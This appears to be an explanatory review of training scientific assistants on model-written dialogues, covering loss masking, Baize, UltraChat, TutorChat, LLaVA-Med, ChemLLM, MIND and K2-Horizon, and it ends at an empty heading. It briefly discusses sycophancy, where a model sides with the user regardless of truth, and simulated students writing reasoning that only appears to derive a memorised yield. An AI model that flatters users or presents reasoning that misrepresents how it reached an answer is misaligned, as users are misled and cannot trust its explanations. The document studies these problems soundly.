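# Model-written conversations as training data for scientific assistants, and the risks of self-generated data

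## What training on model-written conversations means

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. After this stage, called pre-training, the model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of example answers until it produces answers of the same kind.

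People can write those example answers, and so can another model. A model that writes them is called a teacher model, and the model that trains on them, usually a smaller one, is its student model. Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an older form in which a small network learned to match the probabilities that a large one gave, often so that the small one could run on a phone. The companies that own the strongest language models keep the models' inner workings private, so developers now more often prompt the teacher for text on a chosen skill or subject and fine-tune the student on that text.

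That text is often a conversation. Each message is called a turn, and a multi-turn conversation has several exchanges that build on one another. If a model wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, the conversation is called a synthetic dialogue.

Textbooks, papers, reaction records and hospital notes are plentiful, but few of them show an expert working through a problem with someone who keeps asking questions, which is what a scientific assistant has to do. Commissioning such conversations is expensive. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, describe collecting human-written instructions and answers as slow and laborious even for everyday topics, and specialists' time costs more. Cost can limit even the rating of cases, which is less work than writing them. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents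 in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three physicians to rate simulated examination results, but cost limited them to 100 cases, while the automatic evaluation covered 863.

Real conversations with chatbots are another possible source. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baize* that people who post their ChatGPT conversations online may reveal sensitive personal information and may hold copyright in what they post. They instead had ChatGPT write both sides, which produced 111,500 conversations for about $100. That price did not cover anyone who could judge whether the text was true. Developers of scientific assistants have since applied the idea to their own material, as in TutorChat, a set of synthetic dialogues about textbook chapters.

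### How a conversation becomes a training example

The developer joins the turns into one long string, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking, and a program cuts the string into tokens. A second list, the mask, holds a 1 for every token that the student should learn to produce and a 0 for every other. Usually the assistant's turns get 1 and the user's turns get 0. Training then pushes down a quantity called the loss:

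$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta\left(a_k \mid u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, u_k\right)$$

Here $u_k$ is the user's $k$-th message, $a_k$ is the assistant's answer to it, and $K$ is the number of exchanges. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to that answer after everything that came before it. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If $h_k$ stands for the history before answer $k$,

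$$\log p_\theta(a_k \mid h_k) = \sum_{j} \log p_\theta\left(a_{k,j} \mid h_k, a_{k,1}, \ldots, a_{k,j-1}\right)$$

A token in the teacher's answer adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Training reduces the total loss by making the teacher's exact wording more probable. The loss doesn't measure truth, so training pushes the student toward the teacher's false answers just as it does toward correct ones.

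The user's messages appear only to the right of the bar, as conditions. Their tokens are masked, so they add no terms of their own to the loss. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) explains that masked tokens still update the internal state from which the model predicts the answer, and that the training signal from the answer flows back through those updates.

Take a made-up conversation about buffers, which are solutions that resist changes in acidity. The user asks why a buffer works, and the assistant explains it with a mixture of acetic acid and acetate. The user asks what would overwhelm it. Then the user asks for the pH of "yours" with twice as much acetate as acid, and the assistant works it out as about 5.06. Suppose the token counts, with the end-of-turn markers included, are these:

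| Exchange | User's tokens (masked) | Tokens of history before the answer | Answer tokens (learned from) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| 2 | 11 | 93 | 92 |
| 3 | 24 | 209 | 131 |
| Total | 53 | | 287 |

The sequence is 340 tokens long, but the loss has only 287 terms because the 53 user tokens contribute none. Training therefore never pushes the student towards asking what overwhelms a buffer. But the student predicts the third answer with all 209 tokens of history as context, and it needs that history because "yours" in the last question makes sense only alongside the first answer. Three separate questions would not provide this context.

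The history in training is always the recorded conversation, so the student predicts the second answer after the teacher's first answer, regardless of what the student would have written itself. (*Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) applies the same rule to software tools, storing their results in the training examples and masking them too.) An error in the teacher's first answer therefore does harm in two ways: the student learns to reproduce it, and it stays in the history while the student learns two more answers that may build on it. A false premise in a user's message does harm less directly, because the student never learns to write it, but if the teacher accepted the premise, the student learns to accept it too.

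Developers differ on which answers a model should learn from. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The version that answers directly learns from every assistant turn. The version that writes out its reasoning first learns only from the final turn and the reasoning attached to it, so it would learn from only 131 of the 287 answer tokens in the buffer conversation. To train on the earlier answers too, Mellum2's developers turn a conversation into as many as five examples, each ending at a different answer. The buffer conversation would give three, of 82, 185 and 340 tokens. The student would then learn from all 287 answer tokens, but it would have to process 607 tokens instead of the 340 in a single pass over the conversation.

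They also differ in how much weight they give a long conversation. The loss in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) is a plain sum over each example's target tokens, so examples with more target tokens have proportionally more influence, which matters when the teacher is wordy. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* divides each example's loss by its number of target tokens. Under the plain sum, the buffer conversation has nearly ten times the weight of a single question with a 30-token answer, but dividing gives them equal weight.

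Masking is a convention with a reasonable argument behind it but rather thin evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that predicting the user's words wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares runs of the same model on the same 30,000 synthetic examples with and without masking, and the masked run scored slightly lower, at 38.7 against 39.4. The gap was wider with English and French excluded, at 29.7 against 31.8. This is a single pair of runs in a setting where data are scarce, so it is hardly enough to overturn the convention. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes a compromise that gives prompts and responses separate adjustable weights, which ordinary masking sets to 0 and 1.

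### Baize and UltraChat

Baize, one of two 2023 projects that set the pattern for generating conversations in bulk, used self-chat, in which one model plays both the user and the assistant. Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a template and a seed question, and it wrote the whole transcript until the conversation reached a natural stop. The seeds were about 55,000 questions from Quora, a general question-and-answer site, and about as many from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. They then used the transcripts to train LLaMA, an openly available model. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones. The 7-billion-parameter model had 17.9 million added parameters, and training them took nine hours on a single graphics processor.

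Xu and colleagues also made a medical version, an early relative of today's scientific assistants. They took seeds from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers, and generated about 47,000 more conversations. Each seed set only the topic. ChatGPT produced the medical content without grounding, meaning that it had no source text to base its claims on. They cited a report that ChatGPT answered cancer questions as well as the US National Cancer Institute, which gives some reason for confidence about cancer but little about the rest of medicine.

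When the model wrote a whole transcript at once, the assistant's answers came out short. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues had a second ChatGPT instance write new assistant answers one at a time. Turns became about four times as long in the Quora conversations and about twice as long in the Stack Overflow conversations. This method costs more because each request has to include the conversation so far. In version 1.5, they also began computing the loss only on the assistant's answers.

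Ding and colleagues built the UltraChat corpus using separate instances of ChatGPT, one to write the user's messages and another to write the replies. Given only the conversation so far, the model in the user role tended to drift into behaving like an assistant, so the researchers added prompts that assigned it various personalities and, for writing tasks, reminded it of the purpose of the conversation. Afterwards they filtered out excessive politeness, such as "Thank you" and the reply to it.

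Most of their effort went into the opening messages, on the view that an opening line fixes the topic of everything after it. The corpus has three parts:

- *Questions about the world.* ChatGPT proposed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then questions on every subtopic and further questions on every question. A second supply came from the 10,000 entities in the Wikidata database that Wikipedia articles mention most often. About 500,000 questions became openers.
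- *Creative and practical writing.* ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 types of text, and about 80% of the instructions went back to it for more detail.
- *Help with existing text.* Ding and colleagues took 10,000 passages from a web corpus and had ChatGPT write five instructions for each. That should make 50,000 openers, though the paper gives 500,000.

Conversations about an existing text are closest to what scientific developers do now, because they contain a real passage that the answers can draw on.

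The finished corpus held 1.47 million dialogues averaging 1,467 tokens, compared with 294 for Baize's. Ding and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on it, masking the user's turns, and reported an average score of 9.02 out of 10, ahead of 8.96 for Vicuna, the best open model they compared it with. That lead is weak evidence of a better model, because it is a small fraction of the spread in either model's scores and the grader was ChatGPT, which had also written the training data. Vicuna had trained on ChatGPT conversations too.

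Since then, some developers have stopped prompting a chatbot to play the other side of the conversation and have trained a model to do it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) computes the loss on the user's turns in a collection of real chatbot conversations and uses the assistant's turns as context, the reverse of the usual way to train an assistant. The loss also covers the marker that ends each user turn, so that the simulated user learns when to stop. Qiu and colleagues did something similar with hospital records, training a model to produce each examination result from the patient's profile and the earlier results. A diagnostic assistant can then order tests from this model.

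### Teaching once, self-training and the repeated loop

In its original form, Baize was LLaMA trained on conversations in which ChatGPT had generated both sides. This is ordinary teacher-student training, though the name "self-chat" can suggest that a model was trained on its own output. People discussing synthetic data often confuse this arrangement with two others, and then apply warnings about one to another.

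Teaching once means that a stronger model writes a set of conversations and a developer trains a student on them in a single round. Even in one round, the student can pick up the teacher's factual errors, its narrow range of topics and phrasing, and other traits that nobody asked for. It can also pick up private details if the source texts were patient records. Test questions can slip into the conversations and inflate the student's results, and a judge related to the teacher may favour the student for sounding familiar.

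In self-training a model learns from its own answers, normally after some selection. Baize's second version is an example. Version 1.5 wrote four answers to each Quora prompt, ChatGPT ranked them, and Xu and colleagues trained the model further on the winners. They argued that because the model already found such wording probable, training could pick up fine distinctions without wiping out earlier learning. The weakness is that no stronger model supplies the answers. An error common to all four candidates survives any ranking, and whatever the judge happens to prefer, good or bad, becomes the target. Here the selection step carries most of the risk. (Baize's second version is in fact a mixture, since its starting point had learned from ChatGPT and ChatGPT did the ranking.)

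In the repeated loop, the trained model writes the data for its successor, which writes the data for the next. Model collapse, the decline in quality and variety over successive generations, happens in this loop. A single round of teaching can produce a dull or mistaken student, but there are no later generations in which the losses could build up. A developer can easily start a loop without meaning to, by using last year's student as this year's teacher.

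Teaching once also raises a contractual problem when the teacher belongs to another company. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers, with some exceptions, to use outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit using its services to train competing models. The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Distillation is not illegal, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), and Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique. But that September, a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese firms of breaching such terms on an industrial scale. In November, a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) recommended penalizing those who do.

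## Conversations written from textbooks and papers

Most UltraChat conversations began with only a topic or a request, so ChatGPT supplied the facts from memory. A textbook chapter is a safer source for a science conversation, because a specialist wrote it and the teacher model can take its claims from the text. *Language Models as Science Tutors* (Chevalier, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced TutorChat, a collection of 78,000 dialogues that two OpenAI models wrote about such chapters. The paper also introduced TutorEval, a test built to find out whether training on TutorChat produced a better science tutor.

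### Building TutorChat

The chapters came from LibreTexts, a website of free textbooks. The researchers joined short neighbouring chapters until each had at least 512 words. The resulting collection has 1,685 books and 160 million words. About 45,000 of the dialogues, called TutorChat-STEM, concern science, engineering, medicine or mathematics, and the rest cover subjects such as business and the humanities. The average dialogue has 1,800 words over 15 turns.

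Chevalier and colleagues generated the conversations in two ways. For 60% of the collection, two instances of GPT-3.5 talked to each other, one instructed to act as a student and the other as a teacher. For the remaining 40%, a single instance of GPT-4 wrote the whole conversation as a script. The researchers found the GPT-4 dialogues more accurate and more demanding. The GPT-3.5 dialogues contained more errors and sometimes wandered, but they were friendlier and more like real conversations.

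Either method could produce an open-book or a closed-book dialogue, and the two kinds are about equally common. In an open-book dialogue, the simulated student asks the teacher about the chapter. The training example contains the whole chapter, masked, followed by the conversation, so the student model practises answering from a text in its context. In a closed-book dialogue, only the simulated teacher has the chapter, and it gives a lesson on the topic. These training examples omit the chapter, so the student model has to produce the lesson from its own parameters. It also practises asking questions, because the simulated teacher leads the lesson. The remaining 15% of TutorChat consists of exam papers with solutions. GPT-4 set harder problems in this format than in conversation.

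Sixteen prompt templates gave the speakers different personalities. Strong students were confident and knowledgeable, while weak ones were unfocused and made mistakes. In one template, a strict teacher who insists on detail talks with a student who loses focus and asks about things the teacher has already covered. The personalities are more exaggerated than realistic, but the difference between strong and weak students mattered.

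The paper's sample dialogues show how errors get into the training data. In GPT-4's lesson on diagonalising a matrix, the simulated student needs a vector that the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) turns into zero. The second component of such a vector must be 0, but the teacher says it must be the negative of the first. The student offers (1, 0), which is correct but breaks the teacher's rule, and the teacher calls it exactly right. In GPT-3.5's lesson on DNA, the student defines supercoiling as the coiling of DNA around proteins called histones, and the teacher agrees. Supercoiling is the twisting of the double helix upon itself, and wrapping around histones is a different step in packing DNA. Both mistakes are in the teacher's turns, so training makes the model more likely to repeat them.

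Chevalier and colleagues usually computed the loss only on the teacher's turns. But they trained on the full text of the exam papers and of GPT-4 dialogues with a strong student, where the student's words were good enough to learn from. They say these choices added several points to TutorEval scores in preliminary runs, which they did not publish.

### Results on TutorEval

Seventeen researchers with teaching experience wrote TutorEval's 834 questions, which cover 202 chapters that the training dialogues did not use. For each question, the writer also listed the key points of a good answer. In one question, a student asks whether the work done by a force is simply the integral of the force along a path. The key points are that the statement is imprecise and that only the component of the force along the path counts. A model receives the chapter and the question and writes one answer, which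 GPT-4 grades for correctness against the key points. A closed-book version of the test uses 370 questions that make sense without the chapter.

The student model was Llemma-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. Chevalier and colleagues extended its context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens so that a chapter would fit, then fine-tuned separate copies on different data. The last column below is the average score on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder problems).

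| Fine-tuning data | TutorEval | Closed-book version | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.9 |
| UltraChat | 39.9 | 41.2 | 22.0 |
| TutorChat | 48.4 | 50.9 | 21.9 |
| TutorChat-STEM | 47.8 | 48.2 | 21.5 |
| MetaMath (mathematics problems with solutions) | 14.5 | 20.5 | 30.0 |
| MathMix (TutorChat-STEM and MetaMath) | 50.5 | 46.6 | 38.8 |

Training on TutorChat raised the TutorEval score by 8.5 points more than training on a similar number of UltraChat conversations. The gain was slightly larger on the closed-book version, so TutorChat did more than give the model practice at reading long chapters. The comparison can't show which features of TutorChat mattered, because the two datasets differ in subject, length, teacher model and use of a source. Familiarity with the books probably doesn't explain the gain, since a model trained without any of the textbooks behind TutorEval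 did about as well.

The student still scored far below its teachers, GPT-3.5 (68.3) and GPT-4 (85.2). General-purpose models of about the same size, such as Mistral-7B-V2 (50.9) and Llama-3-8B (55.3), also did well without TutorChat. So in 2024 the dialogues were a cheap way to turn a particular mathematics model into a tutor, but choosing a better base model could help at least as much.

TutorChat alone raised the average mathematics score by only one point, as did UltraChat. A dialogue about a chapter contains a lot of explanation but perhaps not much practice at carrying a calculation through to a final answer. MetaMath has plenty of that practice, and on its own it raised the GSM8K score from 28.8 to 60.0. But it left the model unusable for other purposes. The MATH score fell to zero because the scoring program could not find the model's answers, and the TutorEval score fell to 14.5.

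MathMix avoided most of this damage, scoring 55.9 on GSM8K and 21.7 on MATH. The researchers were surprised that MetaMath helped much less when they added it to all of TutorChat, which gave a GSM8K score of only 36.3. They did not explain the difference, but it may be because MetaMath made up about half of MathMix and only about a third of the larger mixture.

### Which dialogues helped

Chevalier and colleagues compared kinds of dialogue by training the same model on different 10,000-example subsets of TutorChat-STEM. They also reported scores separately for TutorEval's 113 misleading questions, which contain a false assumption or an overconfident claim.

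| 10,000 examples of | Misleading questions | Other questions | All of TutorEval | Closed-book version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 dialogues | 33.4 | 46.7 | 45.6 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 dialogues | 25.8 | 46.8 | 43.9 | 38.4 |
| Open-book dialogues | 27.0 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 41.6 |
| Closed-book dialogues | 22.0 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 40.1 |
| Dialogues with a strong student | 20.1 | 47.2 | 43.8 | 43.3 |
| Dialogues with a weak student | 32.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 41.6 |
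| Random sample | 30.3 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 |

With the chapter at hand, it made no difference on ordinary questions whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had written the dialogues, and GPT-4's advantage came entirely from the misleading questions. The choice of simulated student had an even larger effect on those questions, at 12.4 points.

A likely reason is that a weak student keeps making mistakes for the teacher to correct, so a model trained on their dialogues learns from many examples of polite disagreement. If the student is strong and nearly always right, the model learns to agree. Chevalier and colleagues describe the benefit as a reduction in sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user whether or not the user is right.

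Training on open-book dialogues gave better results than training on closed-book ones, even on the closed-book version of TutorEval. The random sample of 10,000 examples had the best closed-book score and came close to the best on everything else, which supports mixing the types. On TutorEval, it scored within two points of the full set of 40,000 STEM training examples, so quadrupling the data helped little. It also scored nearly six points higher than 80,000 UltraChat conversations.

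These differences have no error bars, and 113 questions is a small sample. The gain on misleading questions also shrank at full scale. The model trained on all of TutorChat scored 27.8, below the 33.4 from training on 10,000 GPT-4 dialogues. The MathMix model scored 29.4 on these questions, above UltraChat's 22.1 but far below GPT-4's 75.9, although Chevalier and colleagues write that it is quite robust to them and corrects the student firmly.

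### GPT-4 as writer and grader

GPT-4 wrote 40% of TutorChat and also graded TutorEval, so it might have given higher grades to models that sounded like it. The MathMix model does sound like GPT-4. Chevalier and colleagues noticed that it often copied GPT-4's lists and chose similar examples.

They therefore asked the 17 question writers to grade four models on their own questions without knowing which model was which. Sixteen of them rated MathMix above the UltraChat model for both correctness and presentation. For correctness, the human graders gave MathMix 67.9 and UltraChat 59.4, while GPT-4 gave them 50.0 and 39.4. The gap was somewhat smaller with human graders, but it is still good evidence that the improvement is real.

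This evidence is about MathMix, however, and no human graded the model trained only on TutorChat. Agreement was also weaker on finer distinctions. Fourteen of the 17 annotators agreed on the order of all four models, and GPT-4's grades gave that order on 12 of the 17 sets of questions. On individual questions, the correlation between human and GPT-4 grades for correctness was 0.60. It fell to 0.57 when GPT-4 graded without the key points, and to 0.47 when GPT-3.5 graded instead.

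A more basic limitation is that TutorEval grades one answer to one question, although the training dialogues had 15 turns. The researchers observed informally that MathMix could discuss a chapter coherently over several turns, but they did not measure it. Training on separate questions and answers about the same chapters might therefore have worked just as well on TutorEval. Later work has begun to compare whole conversations. *CollabSciReM* (2026) does this with models trained on 8,620 conversations, which it generates from 700 pairs of research questions and methods in scientific papers.

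### Dialogues from captions and chemistry questions

A source can also be much shorter than a chapter. In *LLaVA-Med*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write conversations for training a model to discuss medical images. They took 60,000 images from biomedical papers, including X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides, and gave GPT-4 each image's caption and any sentences in the paper that mentioned the image. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers as if it could see the image. Li and colleagues started from LLaVA, a general model for images and text, and first trained it on 600,000 plain captions to link medical images with medical words. They then trained it on the conversations, paired with the real images.

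LLaVA-Med raised the chat score from LLaVA's 36.1 to 50.2, on a scale where 100 would equal GPT-4's own answers. With 10,000 conversations, the score was only 39.9. Training on captions alone lowered it to 23.3, because the model stopped following instructions other than requests for a description. Including sentences from the papers added less than one point.

GPT-4 was more involved here than in TutorEval. It wrote the training conversations, the reference answers and 143 of the 193 test questions, and it also graded the model's answers. Li and colleagues also tested the model on three existing sets of questions about medical images, scoring its answers by matching them to the sets' own reference answers. The average score rose from 35.2 to 41.2 before any training on those sets. On the yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, which clinicians wrote, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 61.4%, and guessing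 would get about half of them right. This smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the model learned about images.

A weakness of this design is that the teacher never saw the image, and a caption leaves out most of what an image shows. In one published example, a user asks which devices are in a patient's chest X-ray. The caption mentions a breathing tube. LLaVA-Med answers that the devices may include breathing tubes, central venous catheters "and/or" pulmonary artery catheters, which is more a list of common devices than a description of the X-ray. Capable models now accept images, so a developer repeating this work could give the teacher the image as well.

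Chemistry poses a different problem because much of its knowledge is in databases. *ChemLLM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mostly used templates to handle this. GPT-4 wrote many phrasings of a request, such as asking for the standard text code of a named molecule, and a program filled in the name and code from a database record. This is dull but safe, because the facts come straight from the database. The method produced most of the dataset's 7 million questions and answers.

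For longer conversations, Zhang and colleagues used a prompt called "Play as Playwrights". They gave GPT-4 a single question with its answer and some extra information, and it wrote a script around them. In the script, a human asks the question but reveals the information gradually, and an expert keeps asking for what is missing until there is enough to answer. They told GPT-4 to keep the expert "blind and curious" about anything the human has not yet said. They called this answer masking, which is unrelated to masking the loss. The expert plays the assistant, so a student model can learn from these scripts to ask for missing facts before it answers. In another version of the prompt, they gave GPT-4 a passage from a chemistry textbook and requested 5 to 10 rounds of questions and answers.

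ChemLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, beat GPT-4 on six of the nine tasks in ChemBench, a test of 4,100 multiple-choice questions that Zhang and colleagues built themselves. The score was impressive for a small model at the time, but it is weak evidence that the scripts helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without them for comparison. ChemBench also covers the same nine tasks as the training data and draws on some of the same databases, although they removed overlapping entries. Its multiple-choice questions don't test conversation beyond the first reply.

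### How closely to follow the source

Macina, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Book2Dial*, compared ways of turning a textbook into a dialogue. They used four textbooks from the free publisher OpenStax and three methods:

- *SimSeek.* One small model writes questions from headings, summaries and key terms, and a second finds each answer in the text.
- *Dialogue inpainting.* Sentences of the textbook, copied word for word, serve as the teacher's answers. A model fills in the question that might have come before each one.
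- *Role-play.* Two instances of GPT-3.5 act as student and teacher. The teacher has the whole text, while the student has only parts such as the title and summary.

Four annotators rated 12 dialogues each. Role-play scored best on most criteria, with 97% of its answers relevant to the question, compared with 58% for inpainting and 32% for SimSeek. But about 21% of its question-and-answer pairs failed on factual consistency, meaning the answer did not correctly answer the question. Macina and colleagues attribute this mainly to invented facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because inpainting failed on 27% of pairs even though its answers came verbatim from the textbook, where a sentence could be true without answering the question. Inpainting also tended to produce vague questions such as "What is interesting about this passage?", which almost any sentence could follow.

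*Book2Dial* also compares dialogues written by one instance of GPT-3.5 with dialogues written by two. TutorChat's dialogues can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model, because GPT-4 always wrote alone and GPT-3.5 always wrote in pairs. In *Book2Dial*, the single instance seemed to plan the conversation better. It repeated itself less, and its questions were more varied, with 28% containing "what" or "which" compared with about 70% for the pairs. However, a separate teacher answered more fully, averaging about 85 tokens per answer instead of 35, and the pairs scored higher on an automatic measure of factual consistency (0.75 against 0.54).

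Training on the dialogues brought mixed results. Macina and colleagues trained a small model on dialogues from one textbook, then fine-tuned it on other conversations and measured how closely its answers matched the reference wording. The change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 4.2. With all four textbooks together, the gains were 0.9 points on questions about children's stories, 1.2 on news and 0.01 on transcripts of mathematics lessons. They conclude that the textbook's subject should match the intended use, but their results hardly support this. The mathematics textbook gave one of its largest gains on children's stories, and the business textbook led to higher scores on the mathematics lessons than the mathematics textbook did.

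Role-play dialogues also tended to skim the text without following anything up. Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Raw Text is All you Need*, tried to prevent this with R2S, a method in which the model plans each turn before writing it. The model first picks one of six types of exchange, such as a question and its answer, a question that needs clarifying, or an opinion and a rebuttal. It then generates key phrases and uses them to find the relevant part of the document.

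Planning made the dialogues cover more of their sources. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, coverage rose from 21% under a direct prompt to 41% with planning for Chinese science documents, and from 23% to 73% for Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 estimated these percentages and scored qualities such as fidelity to the document, which also improved. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 on 100 examples, so the estimates are probably reasonable.

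Part of this benefit carried over to student models. Hou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on planned science dialogues, and its answers covered 57% of the source material, compared with 31% when it was trained on unplanned dialogues. Planning improved the answers' fidelity to the source only slightly, from 3.65 to 3.76 out of 5.

Hou and colleagues also trained small models to write planned dialogues, and GPT-4 scored these almost as high as GPT-3.5's. This saves money, but it could start a loop in which models are repeatedly trained on model-written data. The more recent *ConsistentChat* (2025) applies planning to general conversation without a source document, building a skeleton of the dialogue before writing the turns. Models trained on its dialogues stayed more consistent over a conversation than models trained on existing multi-turn collections.

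### Conversations in continued pretraining

All of these projects used conversations for fine-tuning. *MIND* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) used them earlier in training, during continued pretraining, when a model keeps learning to predict large amounts of ordinary text. Neither speaker's words are masked at this stage, so the model learns to produce both.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct rewrote pages from OpenWebMath, a 14.7-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages, as conversations in seven styles. It worked on 500 tokens at a time because rewrites of longer passages lost detail. The student model had 7 billion parameters and had already trained on 700 billion tokens of general text. It then trained on 50 billion more tokens, 33 billion of them mathematical. The runs below used a 4-billion-token part of the collection and differed only in the form of the mathematical text.

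| Form of the mathematical text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| Rephrased pages | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| Two professors | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Layman and expert | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| Interview | 20.9 | 5.9 |
| Two students | 21.3 | 6.2 |
| Teacher and student | 22.7 | 6.0 |
| Debate | 24.0 | 6.1 |
| Joint problem solving | 24.7 | 6.2 |
| All seven styles | 26.4 | 7.2 |

Training on conversations in all seven styles doubled the GSM8K score and gave a better result than training on the full 14.7 billion tokens of original pages, which gave a score of 20.5. The gain on MATH was much smaller.

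Akter and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the teacher model simply passed on its own skill at mathematics. The same teacher wrote the rephrased pages, which did not help on GSM8K. And when a much smaller teacher, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote the problem-solving conversations, the score was still 22.4. These results show that the conversational form matters, but they don't rule out that the teacher's skill matters too. A rephrased page keeps to what the original says, while in a conversation the teacher can use its own knowledge to add steps that the original left out. Even the smaller Llama was far better at school mathematics than the student.

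Conversations between two professors were no better than the original pages on average. Akter and colleagues suggest that experts assume each other's knowledge and so explain little. Consistent with this, the professors' conversations were the closest in wording to the source. But a wider gap in knowledge did not always help. Conversations between a layman and an expert had the widest gap and differed most from the source, yet they gave the smallest GSM8K gain of the six styles other than the professors'. For mathematics, having the speakers work through the problem together seems to have helped more.

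The source text also mattered. Akter and colleagues repeated the experiment with MathPile, a collection of mostly research papers. Training on the original papers gave a GSM8K score of 8.8, slightly worse than training on general web text. Rewriting the papers as conversations between two students raised the score to 12.7, while rewriting all of OpenWebMath in the same style gave 27.3. Research papers contain little of the step-by-step arithmetic that GSM8K tests, and rewriting them as conversations only partly made up for that.

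Differences in training may help explain why mathematics scores rose with *MIND* but stayed flat with TutorChat. *MIND*'s student model was trained on far more text, about two-thirds of it mathematical. TutorChat's student had been trained on OpenWebMath before it was trained on any dialogues, so it had probably already made the easier gains.

More recent work keeps the scientific text word for word and generates only the text around it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, processed 1.8 million papers from the preprint server arXiv. For each paper, a teacher model wrote a request for the paper, an overall plan, and deliberation before each section. The paper's abstract came last. The added text doubled the dataset from 30 billion tokens to about 60 billion. The method resembles dialogue inpainting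 applied to a whole paper, but with one writer instead of two speakers. The training loss covers everything except the request.

They compared this with training on the same papers as plain text, followed by identical fine-tuning. Models trained on the unfolded papers wrote better academic prose and read long documents better, with no loss in general reasoning. The method should limit factual error, since the scientific text comes from the paper and the teacher writes only the planning. But the teacher still writes roughly half of the training text, and that half reflects its habits. Given the same 10,000 papers, a 9-billion-parameter teacher repeatedly wrote "okay", "wait" and "let me check", while a 27-billion-parameter teacher from the same family tended to write "however" and "ultimately".

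## Simulated students and teachers

The dialogues in the previous section mostly explain a text. A scientific assistant also has to attempt problems, and when someone points out a flaw, it has to find the mistake and try again. Textbooks and databases rarely include failed attempts, but a developer can generate them with two copies of a model. One copy, the simulated student, is given only the problem. The other, the simulated teacher, also has the reference answer and gives hints until the student reaches it.

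### Socratic dialogues in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (2026) is the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The developers generated 565,699 science dialogues of this kind, which they call Socratic. Of these, 372,831 start from the Open Reaction Database, a public collection of organic reaction records. The other 192,868 start from MegaScience, a collection of questions and reference answers in subjects from physics to economics.

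Each reaction record lists the reactants, products, conditions, procedure and measured outcome. The developers turned these records into six kinds of question, which asked for a reaction's product, conditions, temperature, yield or procedure, or for the starting materials for a given product. If several records described the same reaction, they kept the most complete one. They also limited how often the same answer could appear and removed questions that mentioned compounds without identifying them.

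Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model, played both student and teacher and reasoned before each message. The student tried to solve the problem without a reference answer, so its mistakes were ones Qwen really makes. TutorChat's weak students, by contrast, made mistakes because they were prompted to.

The following dialogue is made up to show the steps. The question is what main product forms when methyl 4-acetylbenzoate reacts with sodium borohydride in cold methanol. The starting molecule is a benzene ring with a ketone and an ester attached. In the reference answer, the ketone becomes an alcohol and the ester is unchanged.

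The simulated student reasons that sodium borohydride is a reducing agent and that the ketone and the ester both contain a carbon–oxygen double bond. It concludes that both will react, and its first answer is a molecule with two alcohol groups. The simulated teacher compares this with the reference answer, in which the ester is unchanged. Without revealing this, it asks which of the two groups sodium borohydride can reduce under these conditions. The student replies that sodium borohydride reduces ketones quickly and most esters very slowly. It changes its answer to methyl 4-(1-hydroxyethyl)benzoate, which matches the reference, and the teacher ends the dialogue.

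This works well for questions that reasoning can settle, but less well for yields and, to some extent, temperatures. A yield of 72% is one chemist's result on one occasion, and nobody could derive it from the reactants. A teacher that knows the figure can still steer the student towards it with hints. The student then produces reasoning that appears to lead to 72%, and the model trained on the dialogue learns to write such reasoning. *K2-Horizon* gives no results by type of question, so it is unclear how much this matters.

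### Learning from the student's turns

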